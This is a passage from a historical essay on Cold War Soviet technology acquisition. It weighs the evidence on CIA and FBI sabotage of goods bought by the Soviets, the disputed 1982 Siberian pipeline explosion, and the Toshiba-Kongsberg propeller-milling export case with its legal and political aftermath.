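The KGB suffered. It lost most of its Line X post in Paris, which had been one of its largest, and every officer on Vetrov's list became a liability wherever he served next. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who later headed the KGB, reportedly admitted that the betrayal had put the service in difficulty. The Pentagon also thought Soviet intelligence officers were finding it harder to operate around the world.

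But the same 1985 white paper still estimated that nearly 300 Line X officers were abroad. This estimate seems to postdate the expulsions, since the paper mentions that Paris had dropped off the list of largest posts. Four of the six cities still on the list were in Europe: Bonn, Cologne, London and Vienna. So Line X had not collapsed, though its officers may have been less productive than before.

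Expulsions badly hurt Soviet intelligence in Norway, but many of its officers stayed. NATO reported in the mid-1980s that KGB activity there had fallen to a minimum after the government expelled ten Soviet intelligence officers in 1984, in a separate spy case. Yet 49 known or suspected officers remained, making up 40 percent of all Soviet officials in the country. In the United States, the Soviet official presence grew by 232 people in a year, to 1,410 in June 1985. NATO thought about 35 percent of these people were intelligence officers or worked with them.

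The white paper's collection totals should carry little weight as evidence against Weiss, because they may not cover the period after the French expulsions. The average number of requirements met each year was about 50 percent higher in the five-year plan that began in 1981 than in the late 1970s. But if these figures came from Vetrov, they stop in early 1982, more than a year before the expulsions.

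KGB papers from 1985 are better evidence because they were written after the damage. The Bukovsky Archive's *KGB report* (2016) reproduces part of the annual report that the KGB's chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, sent to Mikhail Gorbachev in February 1986. He wrote that the KGB had obtained a "significant volume" of documents on the latest Western science and engineering, and had taken steps to make this work more efficient. Chebrikov naturally wanted to please a new leader, and he gave no figures.

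The KGB was plainly still issuing lists of required information, and filling them, after the French expulsions. *The Description of NASA Workshop Documents Covertly Acquired by the KGB* (Kovacevic, 2021) translates a May 1985 letter from the Lithuanian archives that forwarded secretly acquired NASA material on charge-coupled devices, the light-sensitive chips used in cameras. The letter cited a list that the KGB had issued on 29 April 1983, only weeks after the expulsions. It does not show that a Line X officer in Europe got the documents.

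Weiss was probably also wrong to treat Line X as the main part of the effort. The GRU had been meeting more requirements than the KGB for several of the most important defence ministries, and Vetrov's list consisted mainly of KGB officers. Hired smugglers also kept working. Richard Mueller tried to ship the VAX computers in late 1983, months after the expulsions from Paris.

According to Oleson, about half of Line X's material came from East European services, especially the East Germans and the Czechs. The East Germans were particularly good at getting IBM technology, and in 1985 the Pentagon still ranked their service among the most successful in the bloc. Its officers and agents could keep collecting for Moscow after France expelled the Soviet officers.

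## Did the CIA sabotage the technology the Soviets were stealing?

The CIA very probably did sabotage some of the technology, but the evidence that this did much damage is weak. Vetrov's papers included a list of what the KGB still wanted, and Gus Weiss proposed supplying versions that would fail. The CIA's own journal later printed his account, and retired FBI agents have separately described selling doctored electronics to the Soviet bloc. Weiss is the only source for most of the results he claimed. The most famous story, of an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982, is doubtful.

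### Weiss's plan

By his own account, Weiss met William Casey, the CIA's director, in January 1982. He suggested that American intelligence pick items from the KGB's list and supply its own versions, which would look genuine on arrival but fail later. Casey liked the idea, and President Reagan was enthusiastic. Reed (2004), in *Tech sabotage during the Cold War*, dates Weiss's meeting with Casey to December 1981 and Casey's with Reagan to January 1982. Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary, worked with Weiss on the National Security Council staff but took no direct part in the operation.

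The CIA's project leader and his colleagues compared the KGB's list with export licence applications and other intelligence, presumably to work out which firms and dealers the KGB was approaching. American companies helped make the altered products. The FBI then put these where Line X would find them inside the United States, and the CIA did the same abroad.

Each product had to pass inspection and still do harm in use. According to Reed, the programme's chips passed quality tests before entering Soviet service, then failed only occasionally. An occasional fault can be more trouble than a dead chip, because engineers can't easily reproduce it and may blame the rest of the circuit.

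Vetrov was arrested in February 1982, just as the programme was starting. The Americans therefore knew what the KGB had wanted in 1981 but had lost their best source on its later requests. The list probably stayed useful for a few years, since the VPK often renewed unmet requests.

### Would it have worked if the Soviets found out?

Weiss thought the operation would succeed even if the Soviets discovered it, which would make it rare among intelligence operations. He reasoned that if a double agent warned the KGB, the Soviets were suspicious enough to question and reject everything Line X had collected.

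The argument has some force. Stolen technology was valuable because it saved Soviet engineers work. A few faulty items could have made them doubt many good ones, and checking every stolen drawing would have reduced the amount of work they saved.

The amount of doubt depends on how hard the items were to check. A factory could try a new chip tester on chips it already knew were good, and an engineer copying a circuit could compare several samples. False research was more dangerous, because it might take years to find out that an idea about stealth aircraft was wrong. Mikhail Leontyev, a KGB veteran, told The Moscow Times in 2004 that the service had thoroughly checked its secret purchases. He had his service's reputation to defend, and the checks might not have caught chips designed to pass them.

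Weiss and Reed disagree about whether the Soviets ever discovered the sabotage programme. Weiss wrote that they never did. If he is right, his argument about distrust was never tested. Reed wrote that they discovered it in 1985 and no longer knew which equipment to trust. But Reed also says that in October 1986 Gorbachev had no idea the Americans had seen the Farewell papers. Gorbachev's ignorance is hard to believe, because the French press had published the story and the Pentagon had printed the VPK's figures a year earlier.

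The Soviets could also have learned of the sabotage from a magazine. *Aviation Week* reported some details of the flawed technology in 1986, according to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, and KGB officers in Washington routinely read the magazine.

Nothing suggests that Soviet officials then gave up on stolen technology. In February 1986, after the date Reed gives for the discovery, the KGB's chairman was still boasting to Gorbachev about the volume of Western scientific documents his service had obtained. He probably would not have done so if Soviet engineers had stopped trusting those documents.

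Distrust could also spread to foreign customers who bought American technology legally. Reed insisted that the United States did not tamper with the technology it sold abroad, but these customers had no easy way to confirm this. Buyers of American AI chips now have similar worries about hidden functions.

### The FBI's Austrian dealer

The best evidence that Americans sold sabotaged goods comes from people who did it. The journalist Zach Dorfman interviewed retired FBI counterintelligence agents in San Francisco, including Rick Smith, who ran an operation called Intering in the early 1980s. Slashdot's *How America's FBI Sabotaged Tech-Stealing Spies from the USSR* excerpts his Politico article.

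Smith had seen an Austrian-born businessman walk into the Soviet consulate. A year later he ran into the man in a bar and eventually recruited him. The Austrian already sold American electronics in Europe, and he agreed to pose as a crook who would supply the Eastern bloc with embargoed technology. His customers were Bulgarians working with East German and Soviet partners. Their success in buying it so pleased their superiors that one Warsaw Pact capital held a parade for them.

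The FBI varied the damage so that the buyers would not see a pattern. Some goods arrived looking as if they had been damaged in transit. Others had seemingly accidental voltage overloads when plugged in, or contained parts that wore out early. The agents also made precision tools very slightly inaccurate. Danny Crichton, who interviewed Dorfman for Lux Capital's *Silicon Valley's secret industrial spy war*, pointed out that chip-making tools suited this treatment because factory managers who got bad results from an unfamiliar machine might blame their staff's training or the building's electricity.

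Agents also let some goods through undamaged, because a dealer whose products never worked would soon have had no customers. This risked helping the Soviets. As Crichton put it, if one machine in four works, the buyer has paid four times the price but has a machine it could not otherwise have had. Moscow was already paying smugglers several times the normal price for chip-making equipment, so it might well have accepted that price.

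The FBI intercepted a $400,000 order from Proquip, a company in San Jose, and shipped 6,000 pounds of sandbags instead. The podcast Malicious Life gives the same weight in its story of a 1982 swap, so it was probably describing this shipment rather than mixing up the customs cases of 1980 and 1982.

Intering ran for years and sold millions of dollars' worth of tampered goods, until the buyers became suspicious and the FBI had to stop. Smith and his colleagues were recalling events from about 40 years before and were proud of them, but they were describing their own work and did not rely on Weiss for the story. Weiss wrote that the FBI handled the domestic side of his programme, and Intering may have been part of it.

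### Chips, turbines, plans and false data

The chips are the best supported of the results Weiss listed. He wrote that doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment. The FBI agents confirm selling tampered chips to the bloc, but not where the chips went. They told Dorfman that they had worried about civilian uses but eventually decided that the buyers were taking the goods apart to copy them. Chips used this way could mislead engineers but could not make a missile fail.

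Dorfman told Lux Capital that the FBI's campaign was at least part of the reason the Soviet effort to build a chip industry failed. The campaign may have contributed, but Soviet microelectronics was already about ten years behind when the FBI began it. Intering also sold only millions of dollars' worth of goods, while the Pentagon thought illegal Soviet bulk buying might have totaled billions over two decades.

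Weiss is the only source for the claim about the turbines. He wrote that flawed turbines "were installed on a gas pipeline", but he didn't name the pipeline, the manufacturer or the year, or say what happened to the turbines.

Weiss was equally brief about the faulty designs, which he said disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. Reed describes "pseudosoftware" that disrupted factories, but his account isn't independent because he was working from Weiss's unpublished notes. Soviet factories also had many breakdowns of their own. These would have helped to hide any sabotage, and they make its effect almost impossible to measure now.

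If Weiss was right about the factories, the programme hit civilian targets. A badly designed chemical plant can kill its workers, a risk he did not discuss.

The claim about misleading aerospace data is more believable. According to Weiss, the Pentagon planted false information about stealth aircraft, space defence and tactical aircraft. This would have cost little, and Soviet collectors badly wanted documents on these subjects. Weiss also cited an *Aviation Week* report on the joint programme of the CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI, so the claim was in print ten years before his own article.

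The magazine's report is weaker support than it seems, because American officials had a reason to exaggerate. If, as Weiss argued, exposing the deception programme would make the Soviets doubt genuine secrets, then leaking that the programme was large was useful even if it was small. Neither Weiss nor Reed names a Soviet aircraft or weapon that went wrong because of false data.

In a paragraph about deception, Weiss added that the Soviet space shuttle "was a rejected NASA design", but he didn't say that anyone had planted it. *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion*, published by the National Security Archive, a private research group, went further and listed the design among the things the CIA had deliberately leaked. Soviet engineers had been collecting unclassified NASA papers on the shuttle for years, so they did not need the CIA's help to copy a NASA design. Their shuttle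 also flew and landed safely in 1988, on its only trip into space, so any sabotage of the design did not stop it from working.

False data can even help the other side, because a convincing lie about a weapon has to contain a good deal of truth. Dorfman gave two examples. According to James Risen, the CIA used a Russian scientist to pass Iran nuclear plans whose flaws were too small to stop them from being useful. David Wise wrote that in the 1960s an FBI double agent gave the Soviets altered research on chemical weapons, which helped them towards the nerve agent Novichok. If Wise was right, that deception did far more harm than good.

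### The pipeline explosion

The programme became famous through a story in Reed's memoir *At the Abyss*, published in March 2004. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry gas from the Urengoi field in Siberia to Western Europe and needed software to control the valves, compressors and storage. The United States refused to sell it any. According to Reed, the KGB then sent an operative to steal the software from a Canadian supplier. He wrote that American intelligence learned of this from Vetrov's material and, with the help of "some outraged Canadians", doctored the program before the KGB got it.

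The software ran the pipeline well for a while. Then it reset the pumps and valves and raised the pressure far beyond what the joints and welds could withstand. Reed called the result "the most monumental nonnuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space".

American infrared satellites detected the explosion. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, feared a missile launch. The Air Force's chief of intelligence estimated the blast at three kilotons, about a fifth of the Hiroshima bomb, but was puzzled that the satellites used to detect nuclear explosions had picked up no electromagnetic pulse. Weiss then told his colleagues not to worry. Reed wrote that Weiss took another 20 years to explain why.

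Reed served on the National Security Council staff from January 1982 to June 1983, so he could vouch for the alarm and for Weiss's reassurance, but not for the cause. Alex French reported in *Wired* in 2020 that Weiss was Reed's only source. Weiss died in November 2003, a few months before the book came out.

Weiss's 1996 article mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no software or explosion. It is odd that he left out what would have been the programme's most spectacular success, since he had already revealed the programme and several of its targets, though the explosion may still have been secret then.

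Some people have defended the story. William Safire, a *New York Times* columnist and former Nixon aide, celebrated the explosion in print. French found officials who insisted that the story was true, and The Moscow Times reported that Reed had obtained the CIA's approval to publish details of the operation. The approval proves little, because the agency reviews former officials' books for secrets, not mistakes. The officials' word is stronger evidence, although someone can know that a sabotage programme existed without knowing what it did in Siberia.

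Matt Bivens, a former editor of The Moscow Times, believed the story and was appalled by it. He argued in 2004 that blowing up a Soviet pipeline was an act of war, that it might have killed thousands of people, and that Moscow could have mistaken the blast for a nuclear attack. Governments sometimes take reckless risks, so these objections do not refute Reed's account. But the account needs strong evidence, because it implies that Reagan's officials caused an explosion that alarmed even their own air defence command.

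### The accident near Tobolsk

Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB's office in the Tyumen region of western Siberia in 1982, told The Moscow Times that Reed's account was "rubbish". He did remember an explosion that April, about 50 kilometres from Tobolsk, and said a government commission had blamed it on bad construction.

The builders had failed to put a bend in the pipe to let it expand and contract with the temperature, and had failed to weight it down in the marsh. On a warm day the pipe rose out of the ground and expanded. When the night turned cold it shrank, snapped and threw off a spark. The burning gas shot sideways and set fire to a second pipeline 12 metres away.

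Pilots saw the flames and reported them to the airport at Tyumen. Pchelintsev said that nobody was hurt and that the industrial city of Chelyabinsk lost its gas for a day while workers rebuilt the damaged sections. These pipelines carried gas from Urengoi but were not part of the export line to Western Europe.

The KGB veteran had good reason to deny that the CIA had fooled his service, and one day seems very quick for repairing two burnt pipelines in a marsh. But much of what he said, such as the claim that Chelyabinsk went a day without gas, was specific enough for other people to contradict. He and Reed also both described a huge fire in 1982, in empty country, on a line carrying Urengoi gas, with no casualties.

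Accounts of the blast give different dates. Reed told an interviewer that it happened in the summer, while the National Security Archive puts it around Halloween. April would be very early for sabotage. Reagan approved the plan in January, so the Americans would have had about three months to doctor the software and get it to the KGB, and in that time the Soviets would also have had to install it and run it without trouble for a while. Even in the summer, builders were still working on the export pipeline that the software was supposed to control.

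Pchelintsev said he knew of no other gas explosion in the Tyumen region that year. But the pipelines from Urengoi also crossed other regions, and he might not have heard about a summer explosion in one of them.

The size of the blast is a weaker objection to the story than it seems. Three kilotons is roughly the energy in 350,000 cubic metres of natural gas, which a few kilometres of large high-pressure pipeline can hold. Escaping gas mostly burns over minutes instead of exploding at once, but infrared satellites detect heat, so American analysts may have mistaken a very large fire for an explosion.

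No official record of sabotage has turned up on either side. The National Security Archive, which specialises in getting documents declassified, found no American government papers on the explosion and relied largely on Reed while it waited for answers to its requests. Reed said nobody wrote memoranda about the project because many intelligence officials did not trust the security of the National Security Council's new computer system. That might explain the lack of White House records, but not the lack of records from the CIA, the FBI or the companies that altered the products. NORAD should also have kept some record of a missile alarm, whatever caused it.

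Thomas Rid, a scholar of computer conflict, used the pipeline in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* as an example of an attack that never happened. A review of the book in Inside Story, an Australian magazine, noted that declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage do not mention the pipeline. The review also cites experts who thought it almost impossible to hide such a trap in the simple software of 1982. This objection seems weaker, because engineers who had stolen a working program without its readable source code would have struggled to find a few extra instructions in it.

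The tight timetable and the story's dependence on Weiss are stronger reasons to doubt it. Most likely, a badly built pipeline burned near Tobolsk, American satellites detected the fire, and Weiss later linked it to a real programme.

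## How did Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg equip a Soviet shipyard, and how was the sale exposed?

In the other famous case of the 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union machines for cutting ship propellers. The evidence is much better than for the pipeline story, which rests mostly on what Gus Weiss told a colleague. Japanese police seized company papers, lawyers questioned the staff, and a Tokyo court tried two managers. The sellers lied to their own governments about what they were exporting, and both governments believed them, so no thieves or front companies were needed. American officials raised the sale with Tokyo in 1986, but Japan admitted it only in 1987, after newspapers had reported it.

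### What nine axes can do

A milling machine shapes metal with a spinning cutter. Each way the cutter or the workpiece can move, in a straight line or by turning, is called an axis. A machine that moves along two axes at once can follow a curve on a flat surface. A propeller blade twists and changes thickness between hub and tip, so the machine also has to raise and lower the cutter and keep tilting it to match the surface. That takes five axes, three for position and two for angle.

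Toshiba Machine's MBP-110 combined two five-axis units. They shared one axis, so the whole machine had nine, according to the Tokyo District Court's *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988). This presumably let it cut in two places at once. Wicken's *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, describes each machine as two storeys high, weighing 100 to 120 tonnes and able to cut propellers up to 11 metres across. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives the weight as more than 220,000 kilograms, but the figure is probably in pounds, since 220,000 pounds is about 100 tonnes.

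A numerical controller, a computer that read a program describing the propeller, controlled the machine's motors. Its most important feature was the number of axes it could move at once, because a cutter that moves along one axis at a time can't follow a twisted surface smoothly.

CoCom therefore set its limit by counting axes. In 1982 and 1983, its members could sell the Soviet bloc only controllers that moved two axes at once and did not use a programmable computer. Two axes were enough for much ordinary factory work. Machines that could cut complex curves were also useful for warships, and American officials came to believe that the Soviet navy was using them to make quieter submarine propellers.

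### Five contracts

The buyer was Tekmashimport, a Soviet foreign trade organisation. It approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, which brought in Toshiba Machine. Toshiba Machine was eager for the business because demand for machine tools had fallen after the oil shock of the 1970s. By 1976 it had set up an "SR Project" to sell to the Soviet Union and Romania. According to the Tokyo District Court, these markets were attractive because state planners placed steady orders, paid reliably and wanted little service afterwards.

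Japanese export officials were already watching Wako Koeki because it traded with Vietnam, so C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses and Toshiba Machine's usual export agent, took over the sale. The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*, which reported the findings of Toshiba's own lawyers, said that Wako Koeki knew about the deception but C. Itoh apparently did not. C. Itoh's name still helped the sale because officials trusted a big trading company.

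The Soviet side insisted on controllers from Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker. The reason isn't known, but Kongsberg had recently won its first large Soviet order, for equipment at Volgodonsk. According to the Tokyo judges, Soviet officials also suggested how to get round the export rules.

Wrubel describes five contracts, all negotiated in 1981. C. Itoh sold Tekmashimport four milling machines, with service and spare parts for five years. Kongsberg's trading subsidiary sold Tekmashimport the NC 2000 controllers for the machines and made a separate agreement with Toshiba Machine to supply them. In the other two contracts, each manufacturer promised Wako Koeki a finder's fee.

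The judges valued the four machines at about 4,125 million yen, or roughly $17.4 million at the 1983 exchange rate, and published dollar figures range from $17 million to $17.4 million. Wrubel puts the catalogue model at $4 million to $5 million each, so the price was close to normal. Smugglers like Bruchhausen charged Moscow several times what their goods were worth, but Toshiba Machine seems to have wanted the order enough to take the risk without charging extra.

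Kongsberg's share is less certain. Wicken puts its contract, signed on 24 April 1981, at about $2 million, while King's College London gives $10.4 million. The lower figure is more likely, because the higher one may have been confused with the $10.7 million that Toshiba Machine received for a second group of machines.

The dates also differ, mostly because writers refer to different events. Wicken dates the first Soviet approach to autumn 1979 and Wrubel to early 1980. The parties signed in 1981, and Toshiba Machine delivered the machines in 1983 and the first half of 1984.

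In the second sale, Toshiba Machine sold four smaller, five-axis machines without Kongsberg. King's College London dates the sale to April 1983 and The Christian Science Monitor to 1984; the first is probably the contract date and the second the shipment date. American officials first thought the Soviets had made the submarine propellers with the nine-axis machines, then decided they had used the five-axis ones.

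### Two axes on paper

On 19 May 1981 Toshiba Machine applied to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) to export the TDP 70/110, a model that did not appear in the company's sales brochures. Toshiba Machine described it as a two-axis boring and drilling machine that would help improve Leningrad's electricity supply. MITI certified that the embargo did not cover it.

Toshiba Machine then fitted the machines with two-axis controls before they left Japan, so that they matched the paperwork. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that it was supplying a two-axis version of the NC 2000, made specially for Eastern Europe, but it supplied one that could move all nine axes. When the machines reached the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad, Kongsberg employees converted them back. For the second sale, Toshiba Machine called its milling machines drilling machines, and MITI again raised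 no objection.

A downgraded export model would not have looked strange to a licensing official, because Western firms often had to weaken their products to get them past CoCom. A Norwegian technical magazine complained that local computer makers had to slow their machines down while American ones sold almost freely in the Soviet Union. Customs services in Norway and Japan were not equipped to inspect the goods themselves. Even an inspector who opened the crates in Japan would have found the declared two-axis controls.

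Over 18 months, Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union to install the machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check them. Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed none of this until 1985.

Some Japanese newspapers suspected that MITI had helped. Wrubel cites a report that a MITI employee had given Toshiba Machine a memo on ways to avoid the CoCom rules. But the Tokyo judges, who had the seized evidence, wrote that the ministry's officials had been deceived and that they assumed applications were truthful except in special cases.

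### Kumagai's letter

Kazuo Kumagai, whom Wicken calls by his pen name, Hitori Kumagai, exposed the sale after taking part in it. He worked for Wako Koeki in Moscow, and in July 1984 he helped pass modified software for the machines to the firm's office there, where an employee of the Baltic shipyard collected it. Wako Koeki later dismissed him. He allegedly threatened to reveal the sale unless someone paid him, and when nobody did, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985.

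MITI knew about the accusation by early 1986 and asked Toshiba Machine whether it was true. The people involved agreed to destroy documents and send the ministry a false report. MITI accepted the company's denial and closed the inquiry.

Pentagon officials, however, said they had worked out the sale from a series of clues, which in one version included Soviet submarines becoming quieter. Both accounts may be partly true. American officials first raised the matter with Tokyo a few months after Kumagai wrote his letter, so the letter probably started the investigation or gave it direction. The CIA has kept its sources secret and may have had sources besides Kumagai. Officials who had a detailed letter from a participant would also have had reasons to talk about clues instead, to protect him and to take some credit.

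### What Tokyo would not believe

*The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's internal journal by an officer who worked on the case, describes the American side. In the first half of 1986, American intelligence learned that the Soviets had acquired a large number of important machine tools. The United States formally protested to Japan, which denied the allegations. In December 1986 Fred Iklé, the under secretary of defense, raised the matter again with fuller intelligence. The Japanese government, relying on information from Toshiba, rejected the allegations again.

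The next month, American officials presented their evidence against both manufacturers at a CoCom meeting in Paris. Norway's chief prosecutor ordered a police investigation on 27 February. Japan continued to deny everything until the American press reported the story. The Washington Times did so on 20 March, five weeks before the Detroit newspaper that Wrubel credits with disclosing it. MITI reopened its inquiry, and Toshiba Machine gave it another set of false statements, stamped with the company president's seal.

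On 30 April Japanese police raided 14 of Toshiba Machine's offices and employees' homes and took away two roomfuls of evidence. They questioned employees, one for 22 days, and some began to make admissions. Japan acknowledged the violations soon afterwards.

The CIA officer complained that policymakers often didn't understand the difference between a legal case and an intelligence case. Analysts look for the explanation that best fits all the reports they have, including secret ones and ones from unreliable people. Prosecutors need documents and witnesses they can produce in court. Kumagai was an excellent source for an analyst because he knew the details, but he would have made a poor witness, since he had helped with the sale and had allegedly demanded money to keep quiet.

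MITI therefore had some reason for caution in 1986, since it had only an accusation from a dismissed employee of another firm and allegations from an ally whose Congress was angry about Japanese exports. But these were surely enough to justify more than a letter to the accused company. The proof was in Japan, where the Americans could not search offices. Japanese police found it within weeks of starting to look, even though the company had been destroying documents for a year.

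The same problem came up again that August. The CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency found evidence, which the officer called strong but not conclusive, that Toshiba Corporation itself had been supplying chip technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The company owned 50.8 percent of Toshiba Machine, and Tokyo's main argument against American sanctions was that the parent company had known nothing about the milling machines. Japan denied the new allegation too, and the dispute was never settled.

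This time many American officials also wanted to believe the company. One senior Pentagon official said that the CIA should publish and brief only what it could prove in court. Another accused the agency of convicting Toshiba in The Washington Times. In March 1988 the officer presented all the evidence to a group of senior officials. One remarked that the United States had sent troops into countries on less evidence. General Colin Powell, the national security adviser, reportedly left unconvinced and worried that the case was thin.

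Courtroom proof is too high a standard for a private warning to an ally, because by the time anyone has it, the goods have long since been delivered. The standard makes more sense when officials are about to name a company in public or ban its products. But the same briefing served both purposes. The officer had warned the White House that Congress might use the evidence against the administration, and Congress did. State Department officials had earlier got the CIA to bypass the department's own Japan specialists so that warnings would reach Tokyo faster. When the intelligence was no longer useful to them, they insisted that every agency agree on it first, knowing this would cause delays.

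### Too late to prosecute

Even with the papers and confessions, Japanese prosecutors could not charge anyone with exporting the nine-axis machines, because the three-year time limit had passed. They charged Toshiba Machine and two managers over later deliveries instead. Soviet engineers had found faults with the machines, so in June 1984 the company had sent 12 replacement cutter heads, worth about 23 million yen, and then the modified software, worth 739,000 yen.

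In March 1988 the court gave the managers suspended sentences of ten months and one year and fined the company 2 million yen, about 0.05% of the price of the original four machines. The law allowed a fine of up to three times the value of the illegal exports, which would have been about 70 million yen for the cutter heads alone. The judges took into account that the managers had followed orders and that the company had already suffered in other ways. They also found no proof that the sale had interfered with international peace and security, although they blamed it for damaging Japan's relations with its allies.

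MITI's credulity in 1986 thus narrowed the criminal case. If the police had raided the company early that year, prosecutors could probably have charged it over most or all of the machines.

Norway's time limit was even shorter, at two years. A chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) shows that when the limit ran out on 4 June 1987, Norwegian police had investigated eight people and charged one, a sales manager accused of giving false information to the licensing authorities. The government closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, barred everyone who had worked on its East European sales from future jobs with Kongsberg, and replaced the parent company's chief executive.

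In Japan, too, the heavier penalties came from outside the courts. MITI banned Toshiba Machine from all trade with 14 communist countries for a year, which by one estimate cost the company more than $100 million. MITI also barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools to those countries for three months and sent Wako Koeki a warning letter. Toshiba Machine's president resigned in May. The chairman and president of Toshiba Corporation resigned on 1 July, although the company maintained that they had known nothing about the sale.

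### Congress and the sanctions

None of this satisfied Congress, where anger about the submarines added to existing anger about the trade deficit with Japan. The Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most Toshiba imports, a measure that could have cost the company up to $4 billion a year in sales. The House passed its own version.

The Reagan administration opposed both. The White House (1987) argued in September that the real problem was weak national export controls, which only the allied governments could fix. The State Department warned that compulsory sanctions would make allies less willing to cooperate and might provoke retaliation against American companies. It wanted the president to be allowed, but not required, to punish foreign firms. It also objected to writing detailed standards into law, because exporters might use them to learn what they could get away with.

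Events only partly supported the State Department's position. Japan passed a stricter export law on 4 September 1987, after both houses of Congress had voted for sanctions, so the threat had not stopped Tokyo from cooperating and had probably sped up its cooperation. But events also fit the administration's view that severe penalties were better held in reserve, since Japan had already changed its law and the companies had replaced their managers by the time Congress imposed sanctions.

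Norway tried to avoid sanctions by being open about Kongsberg's past sales. In October 1987 its embassy in Washington released a police report, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. From 1974 to 1984, a Kongsberg subsidiary had supplied the Soviet Union with 140 computerised controllers through other countries. Most went first to buyers elsewhere in Europe, which attached them to other milling equipment and re-exported them. Two of the systems ended up in China. The police also found signs that American companies had broken the rules, and passed this information to Washington.

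Norway benefited from spreading the blame, but the report also made Kongsberg look worse by showing that the Leningrad sale was part of a long practice. The report is also hard to reconcile with King's College London's claim that Kongsberg's ties to the state made investigators reluctant to look further. Toshiba Machine's employees also implicated other suppliers. They said they had seen a French machine, made by Forest Line, cutting a "very twisted propeller" at the Baltic shipyard. The State Department accepted that several Western companies had been involved for years, and Senate staff pressed France, Italy, West Germany, Britain and Japan to investigate.

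*Public Law 100-418*, a large trade act that President Reagan signed in August 1988, nonetheless named only the two groups of companies. For three years, it banned imports of products made by Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, and stopped the American government from buying from either company. Their parent companies were barred only from selling to the government. All these bans had exceptions, including for spare parts, routine servicing and contracts made before 30 June 1987. Toshiba could still sell televisions and computers to the American public, so the law was far milder than the Senate's original ban. Reagan put the sanctions into effect by executive order that December.

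Congress separately banned the Defense Department from buying Toshiba products to sell in shops on military bases. The version of the ban in force until December 1991 exempted microwave ovens made in the United States, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix—War and National Defense*.

The rules for future cases were harsher. If a foreign company broke CoCom controls and substantially helped Soviet forces in an important field, the president had to ban its products from the American market and the company from government contracts for two to five years, with similar exceptions. The ban also covered its parent company if the parent had knowingly taken part or its government lacked an effective export control system. A large company could therefore lose its American sales because its government's controls were weak, which gave it a reason to lobby for better ones. The attorney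 general could also sue violators for the cost of restoring American military preparedness.

### Reform in Japan, Norway and CoCom

Before 1987, Japan had a weak legal basis for enforcing CoCom controls. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court ruled that MITI had acted illegally when it refused, on CoCom grounds, to let an exhibition send 19 items to China. The court found that the law allowed export restrictions only for economic reasons. According to Nomos Corporation's *Japan's Strategic Trade Controls*, MITI kept enforcing the CoCom restrictions anyway, and exporters rarely challenged it. The 1987 law let the government restrict exports to protect international peace and security. It also raised the maximum prison term and the time limit for prosecution from three years to five, and made attempted violations a crime.

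MITI increased its export control staff from 40 to 103 and had senior officials review the most sensitive applications every week. It also urged companies to set up internal checks, and nearly 2,200 did so over the next few years. Toshiba Corporation made its 300 or more subsidiaries get approval from headquarters before selling strategic goods.

Norway's government proposed a ten-year time limit, prison terms of up to five years, and controls on services, technology and goods in transit. It also planned to add four licensing officers to the six officials already doing this work. At a special meeting in July 1987, CoCom's members agreed to pay more attention to licensing and enforcement. Congress also wanted CoCom to publish its lists, standardise export documents and drop controls that no longer served a purpose. But CoCom still couldn't compel its members to act, so most of the improvement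 had to come from national governments.

The changes had an effect in Japan, at least for a while. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported in March 1988 that exports to the Soviet Union were down about 20 percent and hardly any machinery had gone there in the second half of 1987. The United States accounted for about 38 percent of Japan's trade and the Soviet Union for 1.3 percent, so few companies thought Soviet orders were worth the risk. A Japanese trade expert told the newspaper that businesses were more worried about the American reaction than about leaking technology. MITI, whose main job was to promote trade, still decided when to consult the Foreign Ministry and the Defense Agency.

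MITI set up a special team to look for other violations, but an American tip led it to two of the trading firms it later acted against, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Special Japanese team probes illegal technology transfers*. Japanese courts remained lenient. The National Academies' *Punishment of Foreign Exchange Law COCOM-related Export Violations* (1990) lists five cases they decided in 1988 and 1989, in which the largest fine was 5 million yen and every prison sentence was suspended. Most of the offences dated from before the new law, which may partly explain the leniency.

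Even after the reforms, another Japanese company used Toshiba Machine's method of understating what its machines could do. In the early 1990s, executives at Mitutoyo, which made precision measuring instruments, worried that tighter controls would hurt their profits. According to Toki and Lieggi (2008), the company wrote software, code-named "CoCom", that made its machines appear less accurate than they were, so that they seemed to fall below the limit at which an exporter needed a licence. A customs officer who tested one would have got the false result.

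## Did the milling machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

The machines probably helped, but Soviet submarines had started getting quieter years before the first one arrived. In 1987 many people in Washington blamed Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for most of the change, and some put the cost to the United States at tens of billions of dollars. Several naval officials, Norwegian researchers and the man who had exposed the sale thought this was exaggerated. The milling machines could affect only propeller noise, so the answer depends partly on how much of a submarine's noise comes from its propeller.

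### Where the noise comes from

During the Cold War, navies hunted submarines mainly by listening. The United States laid chains of underwater microphones, known as SOSUS, on the seabed and towed others behind ships and submarines. Sound carries very far in deep water. Ira Dyer, an ocean engineering professor quoted by Wrubel, said listeners off Virginia could hear a single watt of sound from a propeller in the Strait of Gibraltar.

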